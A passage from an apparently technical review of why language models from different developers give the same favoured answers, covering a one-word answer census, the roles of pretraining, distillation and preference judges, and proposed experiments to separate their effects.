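If models from different companies favour the same answers, the companies must have something in common, such as their training text, the source of their example answers, or the tastes of whoever judges the answers. If one company's training examples were full of lighthouses, that could explain why its models keep writing about lighthouses, but not why other companies' models do too.

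Agreement between models is mainly evidence about which answer dominates, though it is much easier to see when each model's replies are concentrated on that answer. In the invented table of metaphors, replies from two companies that use the same base model would match 21% of the time. If each company separately applied recipe A, which only sharpens the distribution, the rate would rise to 78%, even though nothing in their post-training favoured the river. If one company used recipe A and the other recipe B, their models' replies would be equally concentrated but would match only 19% of the time. Finished assistants can therefore agree without sharing post-training data, as long as their base models favour the same answer.

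### The one-word census

Parikh's census of 105 models from more than twenty developers is the broadest measurement of this agreement. Ninety-five of its 96 prompts name a category, such as trees, and the other is just "Pick a word." Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and then matched the answers exactly, so the dispute about embedding similarity doesn't affect his results.

Oak makes up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. The most common answer makes up at least 80% of the total in 28 categories, and 58% in the median category. Answers vary much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, makes up only 23%. When free to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time and the next most common word, "apple", 5% of the time.

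The one-word limit does not create these favourites, since oak was still the most common answer, with about the same share, when Parikh removed it. The limit does affect names. Without it, the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

To score each model, Parikh calculates how surprising its answers are given everyone else's:

surprisal(a) = −log₂ [ (count(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

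Here count(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other models gave 790 answers naming ten different cheeses, including cheddar 399 times and gouda 99 times. Cheddar then scores −log₂(400/800), or 1 bit, and gouda scores 3 bits. A cheese that no other model named scores about 9.6 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

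| Type of model | Number of models | Average surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading US developers | 53 | 1.54 |
| Enterprise developers | 7 | 1.56 |
| Chinese developers | 27 | 1.59 |
| Search-based | 1 | 2.03 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Tuned for personas or by hobbyist communities | 6 | 2.50 |

The most conventional models are heavily post-trained assistants, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest score, 1.00. Lightly tuned and persona-tuned models are the least conventional. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the highest score, 5.30, and 32% of its answers came from no other model.

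Most of these unconventional models still favour the common answers but spread their responses more widely. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, where a model should always give its most probable answer. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Only 58 of the 105 services applied the temperature setting, so he could not check every model this way. The 87 models in the first three rows of the table also have the same top answer as the other 18 in 82 of the 96 categories. Heavy post-training seems to affect how strongly a model prefers the common favourite more than which answer it prefers.

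The models also agree on less common answers. Tesla makes up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison, and mustard makes up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found similar overlap in a fluency test, where the task is to list words that begin with a given letter. For an average pair of its 21 models, the larger vocabulary contained 74% of the smaller one, so pooling the models added little variety. A cause that supplied only one answer per question would not explain these shared second choices.

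### Are people just as predictable?

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those of US students who had listed examples of the same categories around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For example, 31% of students named oak first when listing trees. The two exceptions were occupation, which was nearly a tie, and country, where the students' answers were more concentrated because two thirds of them named the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers.

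Parikh also gave each model a single vote, because eight answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from eight people. In the 14 categories with complete student data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

The models' most common answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' answers were ones that at least one student gave. Some answers that are popular among the students are very rare among the models. For example, 14% of the students named orange as their first fruit, but it accounts for only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

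The students were writing lists, which may have affected which answer they put first. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* made a closer comparison by asking 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many weeks late a building project may be. The models' answers were again more alike than the people's.

### Are the favourites just common words?

The simplest explanation based on pretraining is that models give the words they have seen most often. Parikh tested this with a list of word frequencies from several large collections of text. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a top answer that was also the most frequent word in the list among the models' answers. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of the models' 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

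He also calculated that if models drew from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would get 12% on average. It actually gets 63%. Sharpening could not explain the difference, because it would increase potato's lead over carrot. Frequency does have some influence, since more frequent words tend to be more common answers within a category, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

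This rules out raw word frequency as the main cause, but the pretraining account doesn't depend on it, because a base model learns how likely a word is in a given context. Carrots may be given as an example of a vegetable more often than potatoes, even if potatoes appear in more recipes. "Serendipity" is rare in general but could be common in discussions of people's favourite words. Raw counts also include other meanings, so a count for the flower "rose" includes the verb in "prices rose". A better test would be to search an open training corpus for passages that resemble the question and count the answers there.

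The probabilities that Parikh read from base models already reflect context, and these models ranked the overall favourite first in most categories. So pretraining probably supplies many of the shared favourites, even though word frequency doesn't predict them.

### Overlapping web text

Many developers train on Wikipedia and on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that ideal base models would agree even if they had trained on different documents from the same distribution, but finds that real models fall short of this. When researchers trained the same model from different random starting points, the resulting models came to agree on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the". On other words, they could disagree more than they had before training. Models trained on the same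 text can therefore still give different answers, especially when the answer is a rare word.

A controlled experiment shows that shared data makes models more alike internally. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small language models on stories or Shakespeare and varied how much of the text both models saw, from none to all of it. They compared which inputs each model represented as similar, and these similarities matched more closely when the models shared more text. However, both models in a pair had the same design, all the models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment didn't compare their answers to open questions.

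Evidence from larger models is less direct but concerns answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time in another. Because these answers were wrong, the agreement can't be explained by both models having learned the correct answer. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, which would be expected if better models fit the same text more closely, though their post-training may also have been more similar.

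Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models from different developers for metaphors. The models had the same most common metaphor for doubt, and also for language, but not for time, nostalgia or hope. Overlapping training text seems able to produce some of the most common metaphors that models share, but not all of them.

### Chatbot text on the web

Some of the shared answers probably did not come from human writing. The name Elara is common in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four companies' models but almost absent from published novels. Amateur stories from Reddit and the novels had similar rates of the 11 words that recur in the models' stories. Models could have learned such a name from other models' writing, on the web or in post-training data.

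Some evidence suggests that base models absorb chatbot text. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would misstate which company made them. Base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 did so more often than the tuned versions. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of training on another model's outputs. These errors could equally come from chatbot conversations on ordinary web pages, and post-training may then have taught each model its own name.

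If chatbot text on the web were the main cause of agreement, models should have become more conventional as that text accumulated. Parikh found this trend across six major developers' releases, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal, but the mix of small and large models had also changed over time. When he compared only models in the same size tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which chance could easily explain. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so.

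The favourites are also older than most of this text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, gave the overall favourite in 60% of its answers, and it can hardly have learned the favourites from ChatGPT's output. Later models may have learned them from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT and later models may all have learned them from human text.

### Distillation from the same teachers

Developers can also copy another model's preferences more directly through distillation, in which they train a student model on answers written by a teacher model. The Allen Institute did this with Olmo 3. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other, although legal restrictions limit the practice between US companies.

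Distillation can make models alike. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell two models' replies apart with 96.5% accuracy. After both models were fine-tuned on the same machine-written data, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students of one teacher ended up close to the teacher and to each other. Their similarity is less surprising because they all started from identical weights and saw identical data. The students' replies were slightly more varied than the teacher's, so distillation passed on the teacher's preferences without strengthening them.

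Distillation makes a student model more similar to its teacher, but not to models in general. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), training a student on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the similarity between the two models' tool use from 0.59 to 0.72. The student's similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not its teacher, fell by 0.05. Distillation could therefore explain agreement across the industry only if most models had a common teacher, directly or through a chain of other models.

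ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for a common source of these answers. When the classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* had to attribute an unfamiliar model's replies to one of five others, it tended to choose ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of other models' replies to GPT-4o's from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, close to the 4.24 of an earlier GPT-4o version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 3.74 and Llama 3.1 only 3.63.

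Similar replies are weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) trained GPT-2 student models on the outputs of known teacher models and found that two standard similarity measures did not reliably identify the right teacher from five candidates.

The scores also don't match the census. The most conventional model is a Claude model, but Claude models should be among the least conventional if copying ChatGPT made models conventional. This comparison is loose because the studies mostly used different Claude versions. Phi-4 gives the most unusual one-word answers, even though its training used a great deal of machine-written data and the classifier attributed most of its replies to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. This is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a model can pick up another's way of writing without its most common answers.

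*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that different models' replies were close in meaning but differed much more in their use of bold and italic text. If the models had been trained on whole replies from one teacher model, they would probably share its formatting too, unless their developers changed it in later training.

### Judges with similar tastes

Companies that never exchanged data could still train their models toward the same answers if their raters had the same preferences. A general preference for typical text would make any answer that the base models already favored in common even more likely. More specific preferences could change which answer is most likely, and a study of brand names provides some evidence that they do.

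When asked to name a running shoe brand, models usually say Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they say Brooks. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models for a recommendation in 42 product categories and then asked which brand they would pick. In 26 categories, the brand models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. Models from different developers switched to the same brands, such as Firefox instead of Chrome and Signal instead of WhatsApp.

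He then tracked the choice through training in two Olmo models and Tülu 3, giving each checkpoint the same short list of brands. SFT mostly left the choice unchanged. DPO raised the recommended brand's share relative to the named brand's by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. The models can hardly have learned this from examples, because in 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs, the preferred answers to relevant requests name the recommended brand only three times.

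Parikh suspects that the preference came from the judges, such as GPT-4o, which rated the answers for Tülu's preference data. Where GPT-4o's own recommendation differed from the Tülu base model's favourite, DPO moved Tülu's choice 8 points towards GPT-4o's (90% interval 2 to 14). The effect is small, and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. All three pipelines also come from the Allen Institute. In the smaller Olmo model, the sampled answers changed during reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

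Pretraining contributes here too. Tülu's base model completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, but completed a recommendation with Firefox in 13 of 20. The base model already associated Firefox with recommendations, and preference tuning may have made the finished model's answers more like recommendations.

Judges can explain agreement across companies only if different judges have similar preferences. Evidence from reward models only partly supports this. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that reward models built on different base models started with different biases but had similar ones after training. By contrast, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama favoured words about agency, while those based on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with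 others. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one set of reward models a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Companies that used the same preference data could therefore end up with similar judges, but this is less likely if each company collects its own data.

Judges also explain agreement on recommendations better than agreement on answers like the name of a tree. There are reasons to recommend one browser over another, but no reason to score "oak" above "maple" when the request is only to name a tree. In the earlier comparison of training stages, DPO added little to agreement on such one-word answers.

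### Agreement that none of these causes predicts well

DeepSeek's models are hard to explain by pretraining alone. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 census categories. Later training can evidently move a model away from the shared favourites. The two models are also hard to explain by distillation. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on outputs from its reasoning model R1, and V3.2's training lineage also includes machine-written reasoning, but V3.2 is the third least conventional model in the census.

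Parikh found that models from the same family share more rare answers than expected from how conventional their answers are overall. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected. None of the 5,460 pairs stood out, but 96 questions are too few to detect a shared teacher model from a single pair.

"Serendipity" is the hardest answer to explain. The few hundred SFT examples that contain the word might explain why the larger Olmo model began giving it, but not why it makes up nearly half the answers from models by more than twenty developers, most of whom have not published their training data.

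## How can the question be tested?

Without access to the training data, researchers can rarely trace an answer like "serendipity" back to its source text, but they can still run experiments. They can ask a base model and its tuned version the same question, look for prompts that restore the lost variety, post-train one base model in several ways, or train new base models on different text.

### Asking both models the same question

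A fair comparison gives the base model and the tuned model the same task in the same answer format. Metaphors suit this well because the prompt can stop partway through the answer, at "Time is a", so even a base model will usually continue with a vehicle, the thing time is compared to. Researchers then label the vehicles in the same way for both models and separately count the replies that contain none. They also need several prompts, chosen before they see the tuned model's answers.

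The figures in the following example are invented. People and two models compare time to one of four things, and the percentages include only valid replies. The assistant prompt adds "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt, as in the test by Fortier and colleagues. A chat template is the layout and special markers that software puts around a user's message.

| Source of the answers | River | Thief | Teacher | Weaver | Entropy | Effective number |
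| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 1.34 | 3.8 |
| Base model, plain prompt | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Base model, assistant prompt | 25% | 60% | 10% | 5% | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Tuned model, assistant prompt | 70% | 18% | 8% | 4% | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 80% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 0.69 | 2.0 |

If a researcher compares the base model under the plain prompt with the tuned model in its chat template, post-training seems to have kept the river in first place and reduced the entropy by 0.59. When both models get the same assistant prompt, the dominant answer instead switches from the thief in the base model to the river in the tuned model, and the entropy falls by only 0.14. The remaining 0.45 comes from the assistant's opening words (0.25) and the chat template (0.20). The template's share is hard to assign to either account,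 because a template has this effect only on a model that post-training has taught to respond to it.

A study would need a hundred or more questions, because a single question provides little evidence. It would report how often the tuned model keeps the base model's dominant answer and how much entropy it loses on average. The pretraining account would gain support if the base model usually had the same dominant answer under most of the prompts and its answers were nearly as narrow as the tuned model's under a matched prompt. The alignment account would gain support if the base model's answers stayed varied under every reasonable prompt and post-training often changed the dominant answer.

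Small samples can give the wrong favourite. With 100 valid replies from the base model under the plain prompt, the thief would tie with or beat the river about one time in eight by chance. With 1,000 replies this would almost never happen. One-word answers may also show more narrowing than there is in a whole poem or story, because Parikh cites evidence that alignment concentrates probability most at the start of a reply, and a one-word answer consists only of that start.

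In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared stories written by base and tuned versions of eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every story began "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as its location, its genre and the main character's name. The labels had higher entropy for base models than for tuned ones. Entropy rose with model size among the base models but fell among the tuned ones.

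This is good evidence that post-training adds concentration, but average entropy doesn't show whether the base and tuned models used the same names and places most often. The shared opening also prompts a base model to write fairy tales in general, so this test would miss any narrower set of stories that the base model produces only when writing as an assistant.

Human answers would show whether the base model exaggerates people's habits, but they are hard to collect because people now use chatbots to answer online surveys. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned their own pilot for this reason, and they recommend attention checks and some way to verify where each answer came from. Older data avoid the problem for some tasks, as with the lists from around 2004 that Parikh used. People's answers can also be very uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of "as busy as a", which most people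 would probably complete with "bee".

### Can prompting bring the variety back?

A tuned model that nearly always compares time to a river may have lost the ability to make other comparisons, or it may still be able to make them but rarely do so. If a prompt can elicit them, post-training did not erase that ability.

The best-known prompt of this kind is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. The user can also ask only for replies with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers a request for one joke with a stock joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set. They expect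 this set to resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced outputs that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, according to an embedding measure. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and verbalized sampling raised the average rating from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

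Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 over the course of post-training, defining diversity as one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests.

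The direct figures fit poorly with typicality bias as the main cause. The theory concerns preference data, but 71% of the fall in diversity had happened by the end of SFT, before preference tuning began. Some of that early fall may not be a loss of ideas, since base-model poems that wander off the subject would raise the starting diversity figure.

Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come just from asking for a list. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised the human rating to 2.93, though the same kind of request raised the rating for poems only to 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to generate all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers after the plain request and 87.2% after a version that also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter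 Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

Lists are varied partly because models tend not to repeat themselves within a list. In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked the models 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and collected 100 answers to each, in five lists of 20. If a model never repeats an answer within a list, no state can appear more than five times in the 100 answers, even if the model would say "California" almost every time it was asked for just one.

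They also averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the states over ten trials and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. The KL divergence was only 0.12, which they take as a sign that the method recovers the pretraining distribution. But a model could also state suitable probabilities by drawing on facts about which states are large or often mentioned. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how far a model's stated probabilities can differ from its behaviour. Across seven target distributions, a model gave a single answer in over 94% of separate calls. When asked in one call to describe a distribution, the same model correctly gave 70% for one answer and 30% for the other.

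Schaeffer and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which was to reword the request. They tested five alternative prompts on their twelve metaphor topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model to avoid clichés; in another, to act as a poet known for startling images; and in a third, to consider what most language models would say and then do something else. All five prompts increased the diversity of the embeddings, and the poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank, which counts independent directions of variation much as the Vendi Score does, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together.

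The change in ideas was smaller. Among replies that could be assigned to an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. However, the share of replies that the labelling model could not assign rose from 20% to about 40%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Prompting made the models' most common ideas less dominant, but the evidence that it added new ideas is weak.

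Even complete recovery would not show what caused the narrowing. In the invented example from the first section, recipe A sharpened the base model's preference for rivers, while recipe B replaced it with one for thieves. Either assistant could probably list a river, a thief and a weaver when asked for three metaphors, and so could a model that was already narrow before post-training. The same prompt therefore succeeds whether post-training amplified the favourite, introduced it or left it alone. Similarly, in the repair of steerability described earlier, the alternatives came back even though fine-tuning was known to have caused the narrowing.

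Researchers have also concluded too much from methods that failed. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the homogeneity in place, and concluded that developers must change training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure can't rule out others, and that the human ratings published with min-p show no gain in diversity. In their abstract, Karouzos and colleagues similarly state that the collapse cannot be addressed at inference time alone, meaning without retraining. The only inference-time change they tested was removing the model's reasoning, which nobody would expect to work as well as asking for different answers.

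Still, no prompt has made tuned models' output fully as varied as base models'. When Springer and colleagues asked tuned models for several different stories in one conversation, the stories became more varied but remained less varied than the base models'. Giving the base models the same request would help to interpret this result. If their stories also become more varied, the tuned models' gain comes partly from asking for several stories at once and does not measure how much variety post-training had suppressed.

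### Changing the post-training and keeping the base model

A more direct way to identify post-training's contribution is to train copies of one base model on different data. The prompts would stay the same, but the answers would come from one chatbot, a different chatbot, several chatbots or people. If the models' most common answers changed with the source, post-training would be responsible for them. If they stayed the same, even with human-written examples, they would probably come from the base model. The frequency of the most common answer would also need to be compared, because it could vary widely between sources even if the answer itself did not change.

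The Olmo 3 comparison by Karouzos and colleagues comes close, but the Instruct version started from a model already trained on the Think data. They call for experiments that change the composition of the data directly. Springer and colleagues ran one on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories, with each set spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. When the training stories covered fewer topics, so did the model's own stories. The same happened when they varied the number of personas (8, 12 or 23).

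This shows that the variety of SFT examples can determine how concentrated a model's answers are, at least when the training and test tasks are the same. The result does not establish which answer would dominate, because the topics in each set were equally common.

Human-written answers would also be useful, but they differ from a chatbot's in length, quality and formatting, and they usually come from many writers. Comparing answers from one person, many people, one chatbot and many chatbots would show whether the type of writer or the number of writers matters. An easier version of this test can already be done. Fortier and colleagues taught a base model the answer format with 30 metaphors written by Claude. Repeating the experiment with metaphors by 30 people would test whether the photograph and the map became such common answers because of Claude's style.

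Researchers can also leave out SFT. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 were trained this way, but their rewards came mostly from checkable tasks. A better test for metaphors would be to train a base model on open-ended requests with a reward model fitted to human preferences. If the model's answers became less varied, that would show that SFT is not necessary for the effect. The comparison would have to count only valid replies, since such a model must first learn to answer the question.

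### Swapping data between base models

An experiment with a single base model can't show how much the choice of base model matters. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this by training two base models on two instruction datasets, in all four combinations, a method they call cross-tuning. They studied cognitive biases, such as a preference for a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate, but the design would also work for homogeneity.

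They chose OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model, and Google's T5-11B because the tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. On one test of how prior beliefs affect judgements about valid arguments, tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and tuned T5 scored 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared an instruction dataset. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained on two other datasets gave the same result.

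One could apply this to metaphors by training the base models of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on each dataset. Under the assistant prompt, the Llama base model prefers a river and the Olmo base model prefers a thief. If each kept its preference after training on either dataset, the base model would determine the metaphor. If both preferred the river after training on one dataset and the thief after training on the other, the dataset would determine it.

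The outcome depends on how much the base models and instruction datasets being compared differ. If both datasets were full of similar chatbot answers, the base model would look decisive, but if one mentioned thieves in every answer, post-training would. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the result of Itzhak and colleagues applies to the base model as a whole and doesn't show that the training text is responsible.

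### Keeping the variety learned in pretraining

Springer and colleagues changed pretraining itself in order to prevent the narrowing. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates what a reply is about from how the model writes it. If z is a short description of the content, the probability of reply y to prompt x is

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x,z), summed over all z

R is how likely the model is to choose each kind of content, and Q is how it turns that content into text. Ordinary SFT makes both resemble the instruction data. Springer and colleagues wanted to change Q, because that makes the model a good assistant, but leave R as it was after pretraining.

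In one experiment, researchers had a language model write tags for each passage in the pretraining data, such as its topic, location and characters, and placed the tags before the passage. A new model trained on this data learned to write tags and then matching text. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers put tags between each instruction and its answer but excluded the tags from the loss, so fine-tuning did not directly train the model's choice of tags. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, perhaps with Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story that fits them.

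Researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 12 to 50 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's SFT data. The table gives the entropy of the story labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Base model trained with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
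| After annotation-anchored SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, ordinary SFT left entropy 1.68 below that of the ordinary base model, while the new method left it 0.26 below. The claimed sixfold reduction in collapse comes from this comparison. The largest anchored model lost no entropy relative to its own base model. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost the same with either method (62.3% and 62.4%).

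Both changes to the training were necessary. Adding tags only during SFT produced about as much diversity as ordinary SFT. The fully trained model also lost its advantage when it answered without first writing tags. In the experiment with restricted story topics, the anchored model was much less sensitive to how narrow the training stories were.

These results support the view that concentration begins in alignment, because the ordinary base models were varied and the same SFT data narrowed them. They also show that the narrowing is avoidable, since a model can follow instructions while drawing its subjects from a broader distribution. But they don't rule out a latent convergence, in which a base model is already narrow when it writes as an assistant. The tags come from all kinds of documents, so the method may only bypass that narrowness.

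The quality of the stories is also uncertain at this scale. One published example from the anchored model drifts from rising crime to a decline in the medical field and then to strange cities. An incoherent story can receive unusual labels, which raises the entropy. Springer and colleagues report more diversity than ordinary SFT at the same judged quality, but the same model judged the quality, wrote the tags and labelled the stories.

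### Changing what the base model learns from

Annotation-anchored training changes how pretraining presents its text, but not how often particular answers appear. The closest published experiment to varying that frequency is *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and three collections of solved problems. Two collections used different styles of code and one used ordinary prose, so each had a recognisable format. The experiment then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems.

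A model with 150 million parameters that had learned all three formats soon used only one. With a stronger KL penalty, it still gave some answers in another format, as one would expect from the formula for reward training.

Reinforcement learning did not always converge on the most common format. In one base model, 62% of solutions used the second style of code and 28% used the first, yet reinforcement learning converged on the first. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of second-style text in pretraining. The new base model produced a similar mix, but reinforcement learning converged on the second style, even though solutions in that style had been less accurate at the start. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes another controlled study in which reinforcement learning converged on the most accurate strategy, so accuracy seems to affect the outcome without always determining it.

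The two runs had the same post-training, so the difference in pretraining changed which format became dominant. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that, in general, post-training's effect depends on what pretraining has made available. The result also shows a limit of matched elicitation. The two base models answered in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions alone were not enough to predict that different formats would become dominant.

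Some solution formats lead to more correct answers than others, which is not true of metaphors. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on open questions with equally good answers. Researchers could invent a hundred subjects that appear nowhere else, write documents comparing each one to a river, a thief or a weaver in chosen proportions, and mix the documents into otherwise identical pretraining corpora. Every model would then receive the same post-training, which would never mention those subjects.

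The table shows how two simple kinds of post-training would change the planted shares. The figures are invented and give the shares of river, thief and weaver in that order. In the middle column, post-training cubes the planted shares and rescales them. In the last column, it multiplies the thief's share by five before rescaling.

| Shares in the pretraining text | Post-training only sharpens | Post-training favours thieves |
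| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 78 / 17 / 5 | 23 / 68 / 9 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 17 / 78 / 5 | 10 / 83 / 7 |
| Equal thirds | Equal thirds | 14 / 71 / 14 |

If post-training only sharpens the distribution learned in pretraining, the model's most common answer will change whenever the planted majority does. If post-training itself favours the thief, the thief will be the most common answer with all three corpora. The corpus split into equal thirds is especially informative because it contains no majority for post-training to amplify. If repeated runs on that corpus collapsed onto different answers, the cause would be chance during training, such as the drift that reinforcement learning can produce among equally rewarded answers.

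The same method could test latent convergence. The planted documents could compare a subject to a river 90% of the time in conversations with an assistant and 30% of the time elsewhere. If a tuned model answered "river" about 90% of the time, it would have learned that preference from the assistant conversations, and post-training would have revealed it without adding to it.

Another missing experiment would test whether the homogeneity comes from chatbot text in the training data. Researchers could pretrain one model on text from before ChatGPT and another on the same text with a known amount of chatbot writing added. Comparing old and new web pages would be less reliable, because the web has changed in other ways. Researchers would then post-train two copies of each model, one on human-written answers and one on a chatbot's. The human-written answers are needed because a chatbot's answers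 would give both models the habits that the experiment is meant to exclude. If a model that had never seen chatbot text still converged on the usual favourites, human writing would be enough to explain them. If the favourites appeared only in models trained on chatbot text at either stage, they would have come from earlier chatbots.

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but called it costly and unrealistic. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Springer and colleagues show that pretraining from scratch is feasible with small models, but results from small models may be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the same three collections as their smaller one, it converged on prose instead of code during reinforcement learning, although prose had been its least common format. A cheaper alternative is to add the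 planted documents during the mid-training of an existing large model, but documents added so late may influence the model more than ordinary pretraining text does.
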